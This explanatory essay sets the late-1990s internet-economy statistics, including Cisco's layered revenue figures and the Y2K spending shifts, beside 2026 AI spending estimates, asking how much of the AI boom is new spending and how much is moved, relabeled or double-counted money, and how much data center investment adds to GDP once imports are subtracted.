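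While economists argued about tenths of a point, the press was reporting a much larger number. Barua recalls in siliconindia's *Measuring Internet's Temperature* that in December 1998 a colleague at the University of Texas at Austin invited Barua and Andrew Whinston to propose a study of business on the internet, funded by Cisco Systems. Cisco made equipment that carried internet traffic, so it had an interest in a large result.

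| Published | Year covered | Internet revenue | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 1998 | $301 billion | 1.2 million |
| October 1999 | 1999, estimated | $507 billion | 2.3 million |
| June 2000 | 1999 | $524 billion | 2.5 million |
| 2001 | 2000 | $830 billion | 3.1 million |

The researchers surveyed thousands of companies that earned at least some revenue directly from the internet, and sorted that revenue into four layers, which Cisco (1999) lists with examples. Infrastructure covered network operators and equipment, as well as makers of personal computers and chips, such as Intel. Applications covered web software and consultants, including Microsoft and IBM. Intermediaries were portals and online brokers, such as Yahoo and E*Trade. Commerce covered anyone selling online, from Amazon to ordinary shops with websites. Infrastructure was the largest layer in 1998, at $115 billion, according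 to Tech Monitor. Much of that revenue came from equipment that companies had already been selling and that was now classified as internet infrastructure.

Critics objected that adding up the layers counted the same money more than once. ClickZ's *Net Economy Casts Wide Net* compares it to adding up the sales of wheat, flour and bread. Suppose an online bookseller sells $100 of books and pays $10 to a portal for advertising and $75 to publishers. Adding the bookseller's revenue to the portal's gives $110. Barua and Whinston answered that they subtracted such overlaps, which would bring the figure back to $100, and that they weren't estimating GDP. But the $100 still includes the publishers' $75, which has little to do with the internet. And if readers would otherwise have bought the same books in a shop, the internet added nothing to the country's book sales.

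Cisco nevertheless invited comparisons with the whole economy. *Internet Economy Generates $507 billion and 2.3 Million Jobs, Grows 68 Percent* (1999) described the money as pumped into the American economy and ranked the total above the annual revenue of telecommunications and airlines. The best evidence of what the growth consisted of is in Cisco's *Internet-Related Jobs Grow by 650,000 in 1999* (2000), which reported that Internet revenue rose by 62 percent in 1999 while the same companies' total revenue rose by 11 percent.

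Suppose a company had $100 of sales in 1998, $11 of them from the internet, which is roughly the average that Cisco's figures imply. A year later it had $111 of sales, $18 of them from the internet. Its internet sales grew by 62 percent but its total sales grew by only 11 percent, and nobody knows how much of the extra $7 in internet sales would otherwise have come in by telephone or in person.

Cisco pointed out that 11 percent was almost three times the 4.2 percent growth of GDP. But 4.2 percent was the growth of real GDP, which excludes price changes, while the companies' revenue was in current dollars. Some of the companies' growth also presumably came from taking sales from competitors outside the survey.

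The jobs figures had similar problems. Cisco acknowledged that some of the jobs were new and that others "reflect companies shifting workers". It also treated revenue per employee as productivity, and so reported that internet workers were 65 percent more productive than others. Revenue includes the value of everything a company buys and resells, so a bookseller with few staff looks extremely productive when publishers, printers and delivery drivers do most of the work.

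Using value added removes the double counting, but someone still has to decide which activities belong to the internet. OECD's *Measuring the Internet Economy* attributes between 3.2 and 13.8 percent of American business value added in 2011 to the internet, depending on which activities are included.

### Sales that moved online

Oliner and Sichel calculated how much online commerce could have added to productivity by 1999. They started from a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales, of which $112 billion was between businesses. Most of the business sales were intermediate purchases, which GDP doesn't count separately. Moving a sale online raises productivity only to the extent that it saves labor and equipment.

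Books and CDs cost 9 to 16 percent less online, and Oliner and Sichel took 10 percent as the true saving. At that rate, the $135 billion of goods sold online would have cost $150 billion through the old channels, a saving of $15 billion. This was 0.2 percent of business output, which was about $7 trillion. Because the saving was spread over several years, it added well under 0.1 points to annual productivity growth. Even this estimate may be too high, since online shops were cutting prices to win customers and very few made a profit.

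Official retail statistics show the shift from other sales channels to online ones. The Census Bureau counts a sale as e-commerce when the buyer places the order or agrees on the price online, and reports the total as a share of all retail sales. In its *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the share rises from 0.6 percent in the last quarter of 1999 to 1.8 percent in the third quarter of 2003. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 17.1 percent, or $340.2 billion.

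A rise in this series doesn't imply growth in retailing, because the denominator includes the shops that lost the sales. If a household buys a $50 pair of shoes online instead of in town, the numerator rises by $50 and the denominator doesn't change. The series also doesn't measure whether online retailing saved labor and buildings, as in Oliner and Sichel's calculation, or brought customers goods they couldn't otherwise have found. Those gains would be real expansion, and a share of 17 percent is compatible with large gains or almost none.

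### The Year 2000 problem

Computer spending can also move between years. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so firms hurried to repair or replace them. A company that had planned to buy a $1 million system in 2001 might buy it in 1999 instead. If the system is American-made, GDP is $1 million higher in 1999 and $1 million lower in 2001, and a forecaster sees a technology boom followed by a bust. Growth accounts could also mislead. Statisticians estimate the capital stock from past purchases and assumed service lives, so a working machine that a firm scrapped early could stay in the estimates alongside its replacement.

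High-tech investment boomed in the late 1990s and then fell sharply. Kliesen (2003), in *Was Y2K behind the business investment boom and bust?*, concludes that spending on the Year 2000 problem is an unlikely explanation, given its size and timing, though solid data on that spending don't exist. Communications companies, for example, greatly increased their investment during 2000, after the deadline had passed, probably because they expected profits that never came.

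### When the numbers arrived

| Series | What it could separate | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP with and without final sales of computers | New computer output from other output, but not the effect on users | In the GDP news release by about 2000 |
| Internet Economy Indicators | Nothing: new, moved and renamed sales appear together | June 1999, for 1998 |
| Software investment in GDP | Purchases of software from business running costs | October 1999 |
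| Growth accounting of the acceleration | Making computers from using them, if computers earn normal returns | February 2000, for a pickup that began in about 1996 |
| E-commerce share of retail sales | Online sales from other retail sales | March 2000, for late 1999 |

The first row would have been the most useful to a forecaster. Moulton shows that final sales of computers added 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to real GDP growth from 1987 to 1994 and 0.3 to 0.4 points from 1995 to 1999. Excluding computers, growth was still close to 4 percent a year from 1997 to 1999, so most of the boom came from the rest of the economy. The series does not show whether computers were helping there.

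Economists addressed that question with growth accounting, but the data it needed on capital and hours came out late. When Oliner and Sichel wrote in February 2000, the official productivity dataset ended in 1997, so they extended it to 1999 themselves. They expected much of the extra growth from information technology to last, but business investment in equipment and software began to fall a few months later.

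## How much AI spending is moved or renamed money?

Cisco's internet revenue figures mixed new sales with sales that companies had moved online or reclassified. The largest AI totals also mix new spending with moved or reclassified spending. In November 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027, 47.5 percent more than in 2026. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, account for $51 billion of the 2027 total.

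### Where companies find the money

In 2024, Morgan Stanley asked chief information officers (CIOs), who run companies' technology budgets, where their AI money came from. Of those surveyed, 41 percent said it was net new spending, 35 percent said it came from existing software budgets, and 6 percent said it came from professional services such as consulting. CIOs who had earlier said they wouldn't invest in AI were mostly repurposing software money.

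These figures are shares of CIOs, not of dollars, so they don't show that about two-fifths of AI spending was new. If one bank moves $50 million from its software budget to AI while nine small firms each add $1 million in new AI spending, 90 percent of the CIOs will report new spending even though 85 percent of the dollars were moved.

A firm can also add an AI budget without spending more than it otherwise would have. Suppose a company spent $100 on software last year and planned to spend $108 this year. Instead, it holds software at $100 and creates an $8 AI budget. The CIO has cut nothing and can truthfully report $8 of net new spending, but the company would have spent $108 either way. Alternatively, the $8 might come from the marketing budget or a call-center contract, which the CIO doesn't control. Even if the company spends more in total, the extra money would otherwise have gone to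 shareholders or lenders, who would have used it for something else.

In a more recent survey, reported in Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), technology executives expected their IT budgets to grow by an average of 3.7 percent in 2027 and their funding for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to grow by 31.8 percent. The larger the agent budget already is, the less growth is left for other IT spending. If agents take 5 percent of the IT budget, their increase uses 1.6 of the 3.7 percentage points, and the rest of the budget grows by 2.2 percent. If agents take 12 percent, their increase uses up all the growth.

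Few of these departments seem to be cutting payroll to pay for AI, since 40 percent of CIOs plan to add IT staff and 37 percent plan no change. Fifty-one percent expect AI to raise the total cost of their technology over its life, which suggests that many firms are adding AI to old systems instead of replacing them. Only 13 percent reported significant value from AI tools so far. CIOs are also seeing less of their companies' technology, because other departments now develop about 15 percent of it and most executives expect AI to increase that share.

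Worldwide totals offer a check that doesn't rely on what CIOs remember or choose to report. In July 2026, Gartner forecast that all IT spending would rise 14.2 percent in 2026, to $6.37 trillion. Subtracting Gartner's May forecast of AI spending from that total gives an estimate of non-AI IT spending.

| Trillions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IT spending | 5.58 | 6.37 | +0.79 |
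| AI spending | 1.76 | 2.60 | +0.83 |
| Everything else | 3.81 | 3.77 | −0.04 |

In the forecasts, AI spending grows by a larger amount than total IT spending, so the rest of IT spending shrinks slightly. The share of the AI increase that was moved or renamed depends on how much the rest would have grown without AI. That share is about 5 percent if the rest would have stayed flat, 28 percent if it would have grown by 5 percent, and about half if it would have grown by 10 percent. These estimates are rough because the AI and IT forecasts came out at different times, and the AI total may include items, such as chips, that the IT total leaves out. They also miss any money that came from outside IT.

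IT spending growth of 14 percent is far above the 4 percent growth in CIOs' budgets, even allowing for the different years, probably because CIOs aren't the main buyers. Gartner wrote in May that technology companies and hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest cloud data centers, had driven most AI spending up to then, while other businesses mostly limited themselves to small improvements. Surveys of CIOs are therefore poor evidence of where most of the money comes from.

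### What Gartner counts as AI

The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the full table behind the November forecast in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 | 57% |
| – AI-optimized servers | 528 | 957 | 19% |
| AI services | 576 | 746 | 21% |
| AI software | 458 | 649 | 17% |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 86 | 2% |
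| AI agents and assistants | 30 | 67 | 1% |
| Generative AI models | 28 | 51 | 1% |
| Platforms and data | 39 | 53 | 1% |
| Total | 2,746 | 4,050 | 100% |

Gartner's "infrastructure" category is broader than data centers. Its May definition covers servers, rented computing, networking, chips and "devices", and Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, quotes the same list in September. Servers account for $528 billion of the 2026 infrastructure figure, and rented AI computing is only about $42 billion, according to Gartner's August forecast. That leaves almost $1 trillion for chips, networking and devices.

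Gartner used to list AI phones and PCs separately in its AI spending estimates. In September 2025, it estimated that year's AI spending at $1,479 billion, including $298 billion for generative AI smartphones and $90 billion for AI PCs, which together made up 26 percent of the total. Most buyers of these devices presumably needed a new phone or computer anyway and got one with AI features.

In the same forecast, spending on these AI devices rises by $149 billion in 2026, to $538 billion. But DQChannels reports that Gartner expected spending on all phones, PCs and tablets to rise by only 6.1 percent that year, or about $48 billion, to $836 billion. So even if AI caused all the growth in device spending, about two-thirds of the $149 billion, or $101 billion, would be money that people used to spend on devices without the AI label. The true share is probably higher, because Gartner said rising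 memory prices were making devices more expensive.

The itemized 2025 table also counts some money twice. Its $1,479 billion total is the sum of its lines, which include $209 billion for AI chips and $268 billion for AI servers, but the price of a server already includes the cost of its chips. If all the chips went into servers, phones and PCs that the table also lists, the double counting is $209 billion, or 14 percent of the total. Removing the chips, phones and PCs leaves $881 billion.

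Servers are harder to dismiss as renamed purchases, because cloud companies have bought far more of them than before. Whether the money would otherwise have built something else is a question about data center investment as a whole. But part of the 81 percent rise in server spending that Gartner forecasts for 2027 comes from higher prices. Gartner attributes the rise to new construction and "memflation", its term for the effect of expensive memory on server prices. Kitson quotes Gartner's analyst John-David Lovelock saying that price increases have hardly affected demand. Buyers who keep buying at higher prices spend more without getting more computing.

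AI services are the second-largest category. Gartner describes them as help with strategy, data preparation, integration and deployment, all of which consultants sold before generative AI existed. Gartner's estimate of 2025 spending on AI services rose from $283 billion in September 2025 to $436 billion in May 2026. Strong sales late in the year may explain some of the revision, but to explain all of it, second-half sales would have had to be about twice what Gartner expected. A wider definition or better data is a more likely explanation.

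### Software that acquires an AI label

Gartner expects spending on AI software to grow partly because vendors are adding AI to products they already sell. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to a $30-a-month office suite and raises the price to $40. An analyst who counts only the increase records $10 of AI revenue. One who counts the whole product records $40, although customers were already paying $30 of that. If nobody uses the assistant, the extra $10 reflects only a higher price.

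Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) count only the premium in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper on how national accounts should measure AI. They divide the world software market into four parts and project each to 2035.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2035, projected |
|---|---|---|
| AI products, models, tools and cloud computing | 72 | about 1,900 |
| Extra charges for AI features in older software | 110 | 40 |
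| AI agents inside older software | 24 | 482 |
| Software without AI | 1,034 | 0 |
| Total | 1,240 | 2,434 |

Software without AI falls from 83 percent of the market to nothing, but according to a footnote in the paper, the old programs need not disappear. Their revenue moves to another row as soon as the vendor adds AI features. The extra charges shrink because vendors eventually fold them into the basic price.

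The projection shows how much growth relabeling can produce. AI software revenue, the sum of the first three rows, rises from $206 billion to $2,434 billion, or about 28 percent a year, while the whole market grows 7 percent a year. Of the $2,228 billion that AI software gains, $1,034 billion, or 46 percent, equals the revenue that software without AI already had in 2025. The other 54 percent is growth in the market, some of which would have happened without AI. These base-case projections are very uncertain, according to the paper, but any forecast in which AI spreads to all software will count existing revenue as AI growth in the same way.

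This kind of relabeling doesn't change vendors' sales. Budget reallocation occurs if software firms lose sales to AI companies, and as evidence of it, 35 percent of CIOs told Morgan Stanley that AI money came from software budgets. Much of the money seems to stay with the same vendors, though. Gartner expected that throughout 2026 companies would mostly buy AI from their existing software providers. According to Bontadini and colleagues, extra charges and agents in older software make up $134 billion of the $206 billion of AI software revenue in 2025. A vendor's new product can therefore take sales from its old one, and its total revenue may hardly change. Total sales will show competition from AI companies only when customers leave the vendor altogether.

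### One payment, several revenues

Money also passes from one AI company to another, and each reports it as revenue. Suppose a household pays $100 for an AI tutoring app. The app maker pays $40 to the company whose model it uses, and the model company pays $22, or 55 percent of its revenue, to a cloud company for computing. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent the same share of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The cloud company buys $15 of chips.

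| Company | Revenue | Paid for services used up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Model company | $40 | $22 | $18 |
| Cloud company | $22 | $0 | $22 |
| Chip maker | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $177 | $62 | $115 |

Adding up revenue gives $177. GDP rises by $115 if the chip maker is in the same country, with $100 from consumption and $15 from investment. The other $62 is the household's money counted again as revenue at the model company and the cloud company. The $15 spent on chips isn't double-counted, because buying chips is investment.

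Bontadini and colleagues estimate the size of each layer in 2025. Applications earned $19 billion, model companies $20 billion, makers of development tools $6.4 billion, and cloud companies $27 billion from AI, a total of $72 billion. They keep the $180 billion of chip sales separate to avoid counting hardware twice. They also count consumer subscriptions only as applications, and include only the AI part of cloud revenue. These adjustments stop the same product from appearing in two layers, but they don't obviously subtract what app makers pay model companies, so some of the $20 billion earned by model companies may also be included in the $19 billion for applications.

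According to the paper, model companies, toolmakers and cloud companies sell almost entirely to businesses. Only the application layer has substantial sales to households and governments, and it also sells to businesses. So less than about $19 billion of the $72 billion was final spending, the kind that GDP includes directly.

Gartner's May estimate of AI spending in 2025 was $1,765 billion, about 24 times the $72 billion. With the chips added, the layers come to $252 billion, a seventh of Gartner's figure. The $252 billion is an estimate of what AI companies and their chip suppliers earned, while Gartner's figure also includes phones, PCs, consulting, whole servers and software with AI features. A forecaster who wants to know how much customers are paying for AI itself should start from the smaller number.

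Official accounts can also make AI look less widespread than it is. When a hospital pays for an AI service through the cloud, statisticians record the payment as a running cost of the hospital, and any profit on it belongs to the AI vendor. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the payment is really rent for machines and models that the hospital is using. Their correction for the industries that use AI is:

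true income from AI capital = recorded income from AI capital + payments for AI cloud services

The correction subtracts the same payments from the AI-producing industry, so the total for the economy stays about the same unless the vendors earn unusually high profits. Without it, the gains from AI seem concentrated in a few software and cloud firms even if thousands of hospitals and banks are using AI.

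### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023 and filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

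The headline numbers are usually larger than these because they are run rates, which scale sales over a recent short period up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is more than twice the roughly $38 billion the company had earned in its entire history through September. A run rate helps show where sales are heading, but customers have not yet spent the $81 billion.

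OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, news outlets had put it at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion was an estimate of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's method, so the extra $20 billion involved no additional customers. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's filing uses the larger, gross figure.

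This makes it risky to add the two companies' revenue together. If a customer paying $100 through a partner switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the partner's cut is $20, the companies' combined revenue rises by $20 even though the customer pays the same for the same kind of service. Both companies' revenue grew in the third quarter, but OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat through October and November. Some of Anthropic's growth could come from customers switching between AI companies, but the totals can't show how much.

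Anthropic's revenue is still better evidence than Gartner's totals. Anthropic had no earlier product to rename, so relabeling can't explain its sales. Some of its customers have subscriptions, but others pay only for what they use, unlike people whose new phone happens to include AI. Growth in quarterly sales from under $5 billion to about $17 billion in half a year shows that customers want the product, but not which budgets the money came from or whether those customers produced more with it.

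AI totals from different sources are hard to compare. Anthropic alone had about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $28 billion Gartner forecast for all generative AI models for the full year. Either much of Anthropic's revenue falls under other headings in Gartner's table, such as agents and assistants, or Gartner's figure is too low.

### Suppliers who are also investors

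Some of the money that AI companies spend comes from the firms they spend it with. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on computing from that company. The cloud company's revenue rises by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

When a computing provider buys shares in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on the provider's computing, the share purchase doesn't count toward GDP, but the computing can. If the lab uses it to train a model, the cost counts toward GDP as investment in a lasting asset, even if nobody ever wants the model. This isn't double counting, because real machines did the work. For a forecaster, though, the revenue is weaker evidence than usual that the customer valued the computing enough to pay for it, because the seller supplied the money.

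Anthropic's arrangements resemble this example in part. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing and that all three resell its models. Amazon and Google also own stakes in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". These stakes also affect the partners' reported profits. Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares rose in value. A rise in the value of shares is not new production.

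Anthropic's accounts show that by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, so it had spent about $9 billion of their money. It had also earned about $21 billion from customers since 2023, so customers had covered roughly 70 percent of its spending, ignoring loans and unpaid bills. Only some of the investors were also suppliers, so money going from suppliers to Anthropic and back can explain at most a modest part of what it had paid for computing by then.

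The share could rise. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is more than its run rate in October. It can cancel some of its contracts, but Zinner points out that it must pay for others whether or not it uses the capacity. If its sales fall short, it will have to pay some of those bills with investors' money, and its suppliers' revenue will keep rising despite the shortfall.

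## How much of the data center boom counts as growth?

Technology companies are rapidly building data centers to supply the computing that Anthropic and its competitors have promised to buy. American spending on the buildings and on computers and communications equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to the Harvard economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026). All of it counts as investment, but estimates of its share of recent American growth range from roughly zero to 92 percent.

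### Servers made abroad

Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $100. If an American factory made it, investment rises by $100 and so does GDP. If a factory in Mexico made it, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP doesn't change.

Most servers are imported. Furman assumes that about 90 percent of spending on computers goes abroad, along with 80 percent of spending on communications equipment but only 10 percent of spending on construction. Overall, by his estimate, 75 percent of data center spending goes abroad, and about $25 of every $100 pays for American production.

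Subtracting imports when calculating GDP only cancels an amount that statisticians have already added under investment. If the cloud company hadn't bought the Mexican server, investment and imports would both have been $100 lower and GDP would have been the same, so the imported server adds zero to GDP. The Russian newspaper Kommersant misread the subtraction in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), reporting that AI investment was holding back American growth because imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off it in the third quarter. The official wording encourages this misreading. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP".

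An import means lower GDP only when the buyer would otherwise have bought something made at home. If the company chooses the Mexican server over an American one at the same price, investment is unchanged, imports are $100 higher and GDP is $100 lower. That choice rarely comes up with AI hardware, which has few American substitutes, as the economics blog Econbrowser points out in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

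### The estimates

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. A category that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent a year contributes about 1 percentage point.

In the best-known estimate, Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though they made up only 4 percent of GDP (Fortune, 2025). Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 39 percent in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, using data through the third quarter. Neither estimate subtracts imports. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imported computers, the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3. With imports subtracted, the analyst Joseph Politano estimated the contribution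 for all of 2025 at 0.2 points, and economists at Goldman Sachs called it "basically zero".

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, extends the estimates into 2026. It adds up the contributions of software, data center buildings, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Two outlets reported different results for the first quarter of 2026. Axios, in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, reported 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for net imports, which implies about 1.18 points before imports. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reported 0.63 points, also after imports.

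Axios uses GDP growth of 2.1 percent, BEA's third estimate for the first quarter of 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate*, 2026). Econbrowser uses 1.6 percent, presumably from an earlier release. In either case, AI-related investment accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the quarter's growth.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted | Contribution to growth |
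|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information equipment, software | None | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | Data through Q3 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centers | None | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1, Q2 and Q3 2025 | Information equipment, software | Computers | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Politano | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | 0.2 points |
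| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Software, data centers, power, computers | Part of computers and parts | 0.14 points (0.75 before imports) |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Same | Same | 0.73 points (1.18 before imports) |
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers, software | Computers, chips | About zero |

In the most recent quarter, shown in the last row, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that this was up from BEA's first estimate of 3.4 percent, partly because BEA had raised its figure for AI-related investment. BEA had also raised its figure for AI-related imports, and Econbrowser finds that the two are about the same size. The fastest growth in the series therefore came in a quarter when AI investment, net of imports, added almost nothing.

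### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the national accounts have no line for AI, so each team chooses its own broader categories, which include some ordinary spending. Software, the largest category, is about three times the size of computer hardware and includes payroll programs and other software that firms would have bought anyway. The power facilities that Soto and colleagues count serve factories and homes as well as data centers. Company reports have the same problem. At the end of 2025, only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment was servers and networking gear.

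The import adjustment matters as much. Some imported computers go to households and have nothing to do with data centers, so Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the imports. The part is

capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

If the country imports $3 of capital goods for every $1 of consumer goods, Soto and colleagues subtract three-quarters of computer imports. But the consumer goods include clothes and toys, which are little help in estimating who buys imported servers. The adjustment probably subtracts too little, and so overstates AI's contribution. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) uses a similar method and finds that AI investment and imports roughly canceled in recent quarters other than the second quarter of 2026. That would put the first quarter near zero, compared with Soto and colleagues'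 0.73. Econbrowser probably errs the other way, because it subtracts all imported chips, including those that end up in cars, and leaves out data center buildings.

Stockpiling also distorts the quarterly figures. Suppose a company imports $100 of chips in September and leaves them in a warehouse until January. Imports and inventories both rise by $100 in September, so GDP is unchanged. An analyst who subtracts the import but counts only installed equipment will record minus $100 for AI in September and plus $100 in January. This may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Kommersant links the surge in imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due on December 4, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes most of the difference from the previous quarter to inventories. It may also have happened in early 2025, when companies were stocking up ahead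 of an earlier round of tariffs and computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236 percent.

Carpinelli and colleagues also made an estimate that avoids imports, by summing the value added of the industries that make computers, process data and design computer systems. They got 0.5 points for the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 for the second. Both figures are slightly higher than their estimates from investment because value added includes the services that existing data centers sell. These industries also do much work unrelated to AI, so the figures are better read as upper limits on AI's contribution.

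Stating the contribution as a share of growth makes the estimates even less stable. In the data that Carpinelli and colleagues used, GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and rose at 3.8 percent in the second. The average is 1.6 percent, and 92 percent of that is about 1.5 points. BEA has since revised the two quarters to growth of 0.1 and 4.0 percent, so the same 1.5 points would now be about 73 percent of growth. In the last quarter of 2025, when GDP was initially estimated to have grown by only 0.5 percent, the contribution of AI spending before subtracting imports was 150 percent of growth.

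### What GDP would have been without the boom

All of these estimates sort growth into categories after the fact. They don't measure how much smaller the economy would be if nobody had built the data centers, which we would need to know to tell new activity from reallocated spending. Furman made this point about the 92 percent figure at the time. He said that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, perhaps by enough to make up about half of the loss.

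In November 2026 Furman estimated the counterfactual with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. He first isolated the boom by counting only data center spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which stands in for ordinary computer buying. (Epoch AI, a research group, also counts only above-trend spending on computers.) This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, about half of all spending in these categories. Subtracting the 75 percent that goes abroad leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in American production. The model then accounts for indirect effects. People who earn money from the construction spend some of it, while the Fed raises interest rates in response to higher demand and inflation, which discourages home building and other investment that depends on borrowing.

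In the simulation, these later effects nearly cancel. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The GDP gain accumulated over nine quarters, so it adds a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

This estimate may be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses to any change, partly because economists estimated its equations from calmer periods. The simulation also leaves out software and any productivity gain from using the new machines. Furman thinks such a gain may have begun but calls the signs debatable. But the import share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller.

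The simulation also shows that data center spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so it is not a lasting source of growth. If spending holds at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, the level it is expected to reach by the end of 2026, then by the end of 2028 GDP is about 0.45 percent higher than without the boom, and the gap is no longer widening. Widening the gap to 0.7 percent would require companies to raise their spending by another half a percent of GDP every year.

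### What data centers displaced

A whole economy can reallocate spending, just as a company can. The economist Alisdair McKay writes in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) that private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. AI investment has surged since then, so other investment must have shrunk as a share of GDP. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction of nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power plants fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22 percent.

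The fall from 16.8 to 16.1 percent is 0.7 points, about half the size of the boom. If AI caused the whole fall, about half of the extra data center spending was moved from other investment. Moving money this way can lower GDP, at least for a while. Suppose a bank lends $100 for servers instead of an office building. Total investment doesn't change, but about $90 of the server money goes abroad, compared with perhaps $10 of the office money. American production falls by about $80 until the builders find other work.

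It is harder to establish how much of the decline in home building AI caused. The usual argument is that companies borrowing for data centers push up interest rates. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that most observers blame AI for the bulk of the past year's rise of about 1 percentage point in ten-year government bond yields, but suspects that investors may simply expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. The timing doesn't fit the borrowing argument well either. Most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in the two months before Baker wrote, while housing construction had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. Rates were already high because the Fed was fighting inflation, which would have held back home building even without data centers.

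The evidence on workers suggests more strongly that data centers are displacing other construction. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Competition from data centers would produce such a shortage, although Baker adds that the deportation of many workers has made it worse. If office and warehouse construction were falling only because of weak demand, builders would be short of work. Nobody has measured how many projects were canceled because of the shortage.

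Rising prices are the clearest sign of competition for chips. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have climbed in the industries that supply data centers, including memory chips. Computer prices had fallen for decades before the boom, but according to Baker they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. An accounting firm replacing its laptops now has to pay more or buy fewer. Real spending on equipment unrelated to AI has barely risen in two years.

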